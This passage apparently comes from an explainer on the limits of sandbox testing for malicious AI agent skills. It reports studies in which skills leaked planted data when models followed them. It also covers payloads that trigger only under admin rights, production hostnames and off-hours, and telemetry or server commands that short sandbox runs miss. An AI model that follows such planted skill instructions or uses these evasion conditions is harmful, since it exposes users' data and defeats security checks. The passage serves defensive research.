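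Some of the improvement may come from having a second, more capable model read each skill, as well as from the recorded behaviour. In the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 followed each skill's instructions for up to 300 seconds but skipped harmful actions and recorded why, and its comments became part of the evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues kept these comments separate from the recorded behaviour and did not count a refusal to send a password as a password sent.

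### What a sandbox misses

A sandbox records only what happens during the run. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds, but rtk sends its telemetry ping every 23 hours. A run that short could miss the ping and any data theft on a similar schedule.

Some malicious software also waits for particular conditions. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection downloaded its second stage only if it had administrator rights, was on a machine with a production hostname and was running outside office hours. A test container is unlikely to meet all three conditions, but they are normally visible in the code.

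The result of running an agent skill also depends on which model follows its instructions. Chen and colleagues ran their malicious skills in a sandbox with a planted marker that would reveal a leak. The marker leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the two models didn't receive identical sets of skills and not every attack aimed to steal data. But they do show that a malicious skill can pass a sandbox test because the model refused its instructions, and the user may later run the same skill with a model that follows them.

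Running the software can also miss behavior that depends on a server's reply. Liu and colleagues recorded outgoing traffic but did not forward it, which protected outside systems from the skills. As a result, a program waiting for a command from its server would have received none. Such a test would have missed the file collection triggered by the MaliciousCorgi extensions' server, although it could have caught the extensions copying each file the user opened.

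Even a sandbox with network access records only how the server behaves on the day of the test. The operator can change that behaviour later, as the Air Security researchers did with their documentation page.
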